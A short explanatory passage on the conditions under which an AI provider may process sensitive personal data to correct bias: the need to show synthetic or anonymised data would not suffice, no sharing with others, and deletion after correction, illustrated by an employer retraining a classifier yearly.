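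To use this permission, the provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be adequate. It can't pass the sensitive data to anyone else, which may make it harder to hire an outside auditor. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the normal retention period ends, whichever comes first. An employer that retrains its classifier every year might therefore have to collect the data again before each new test.
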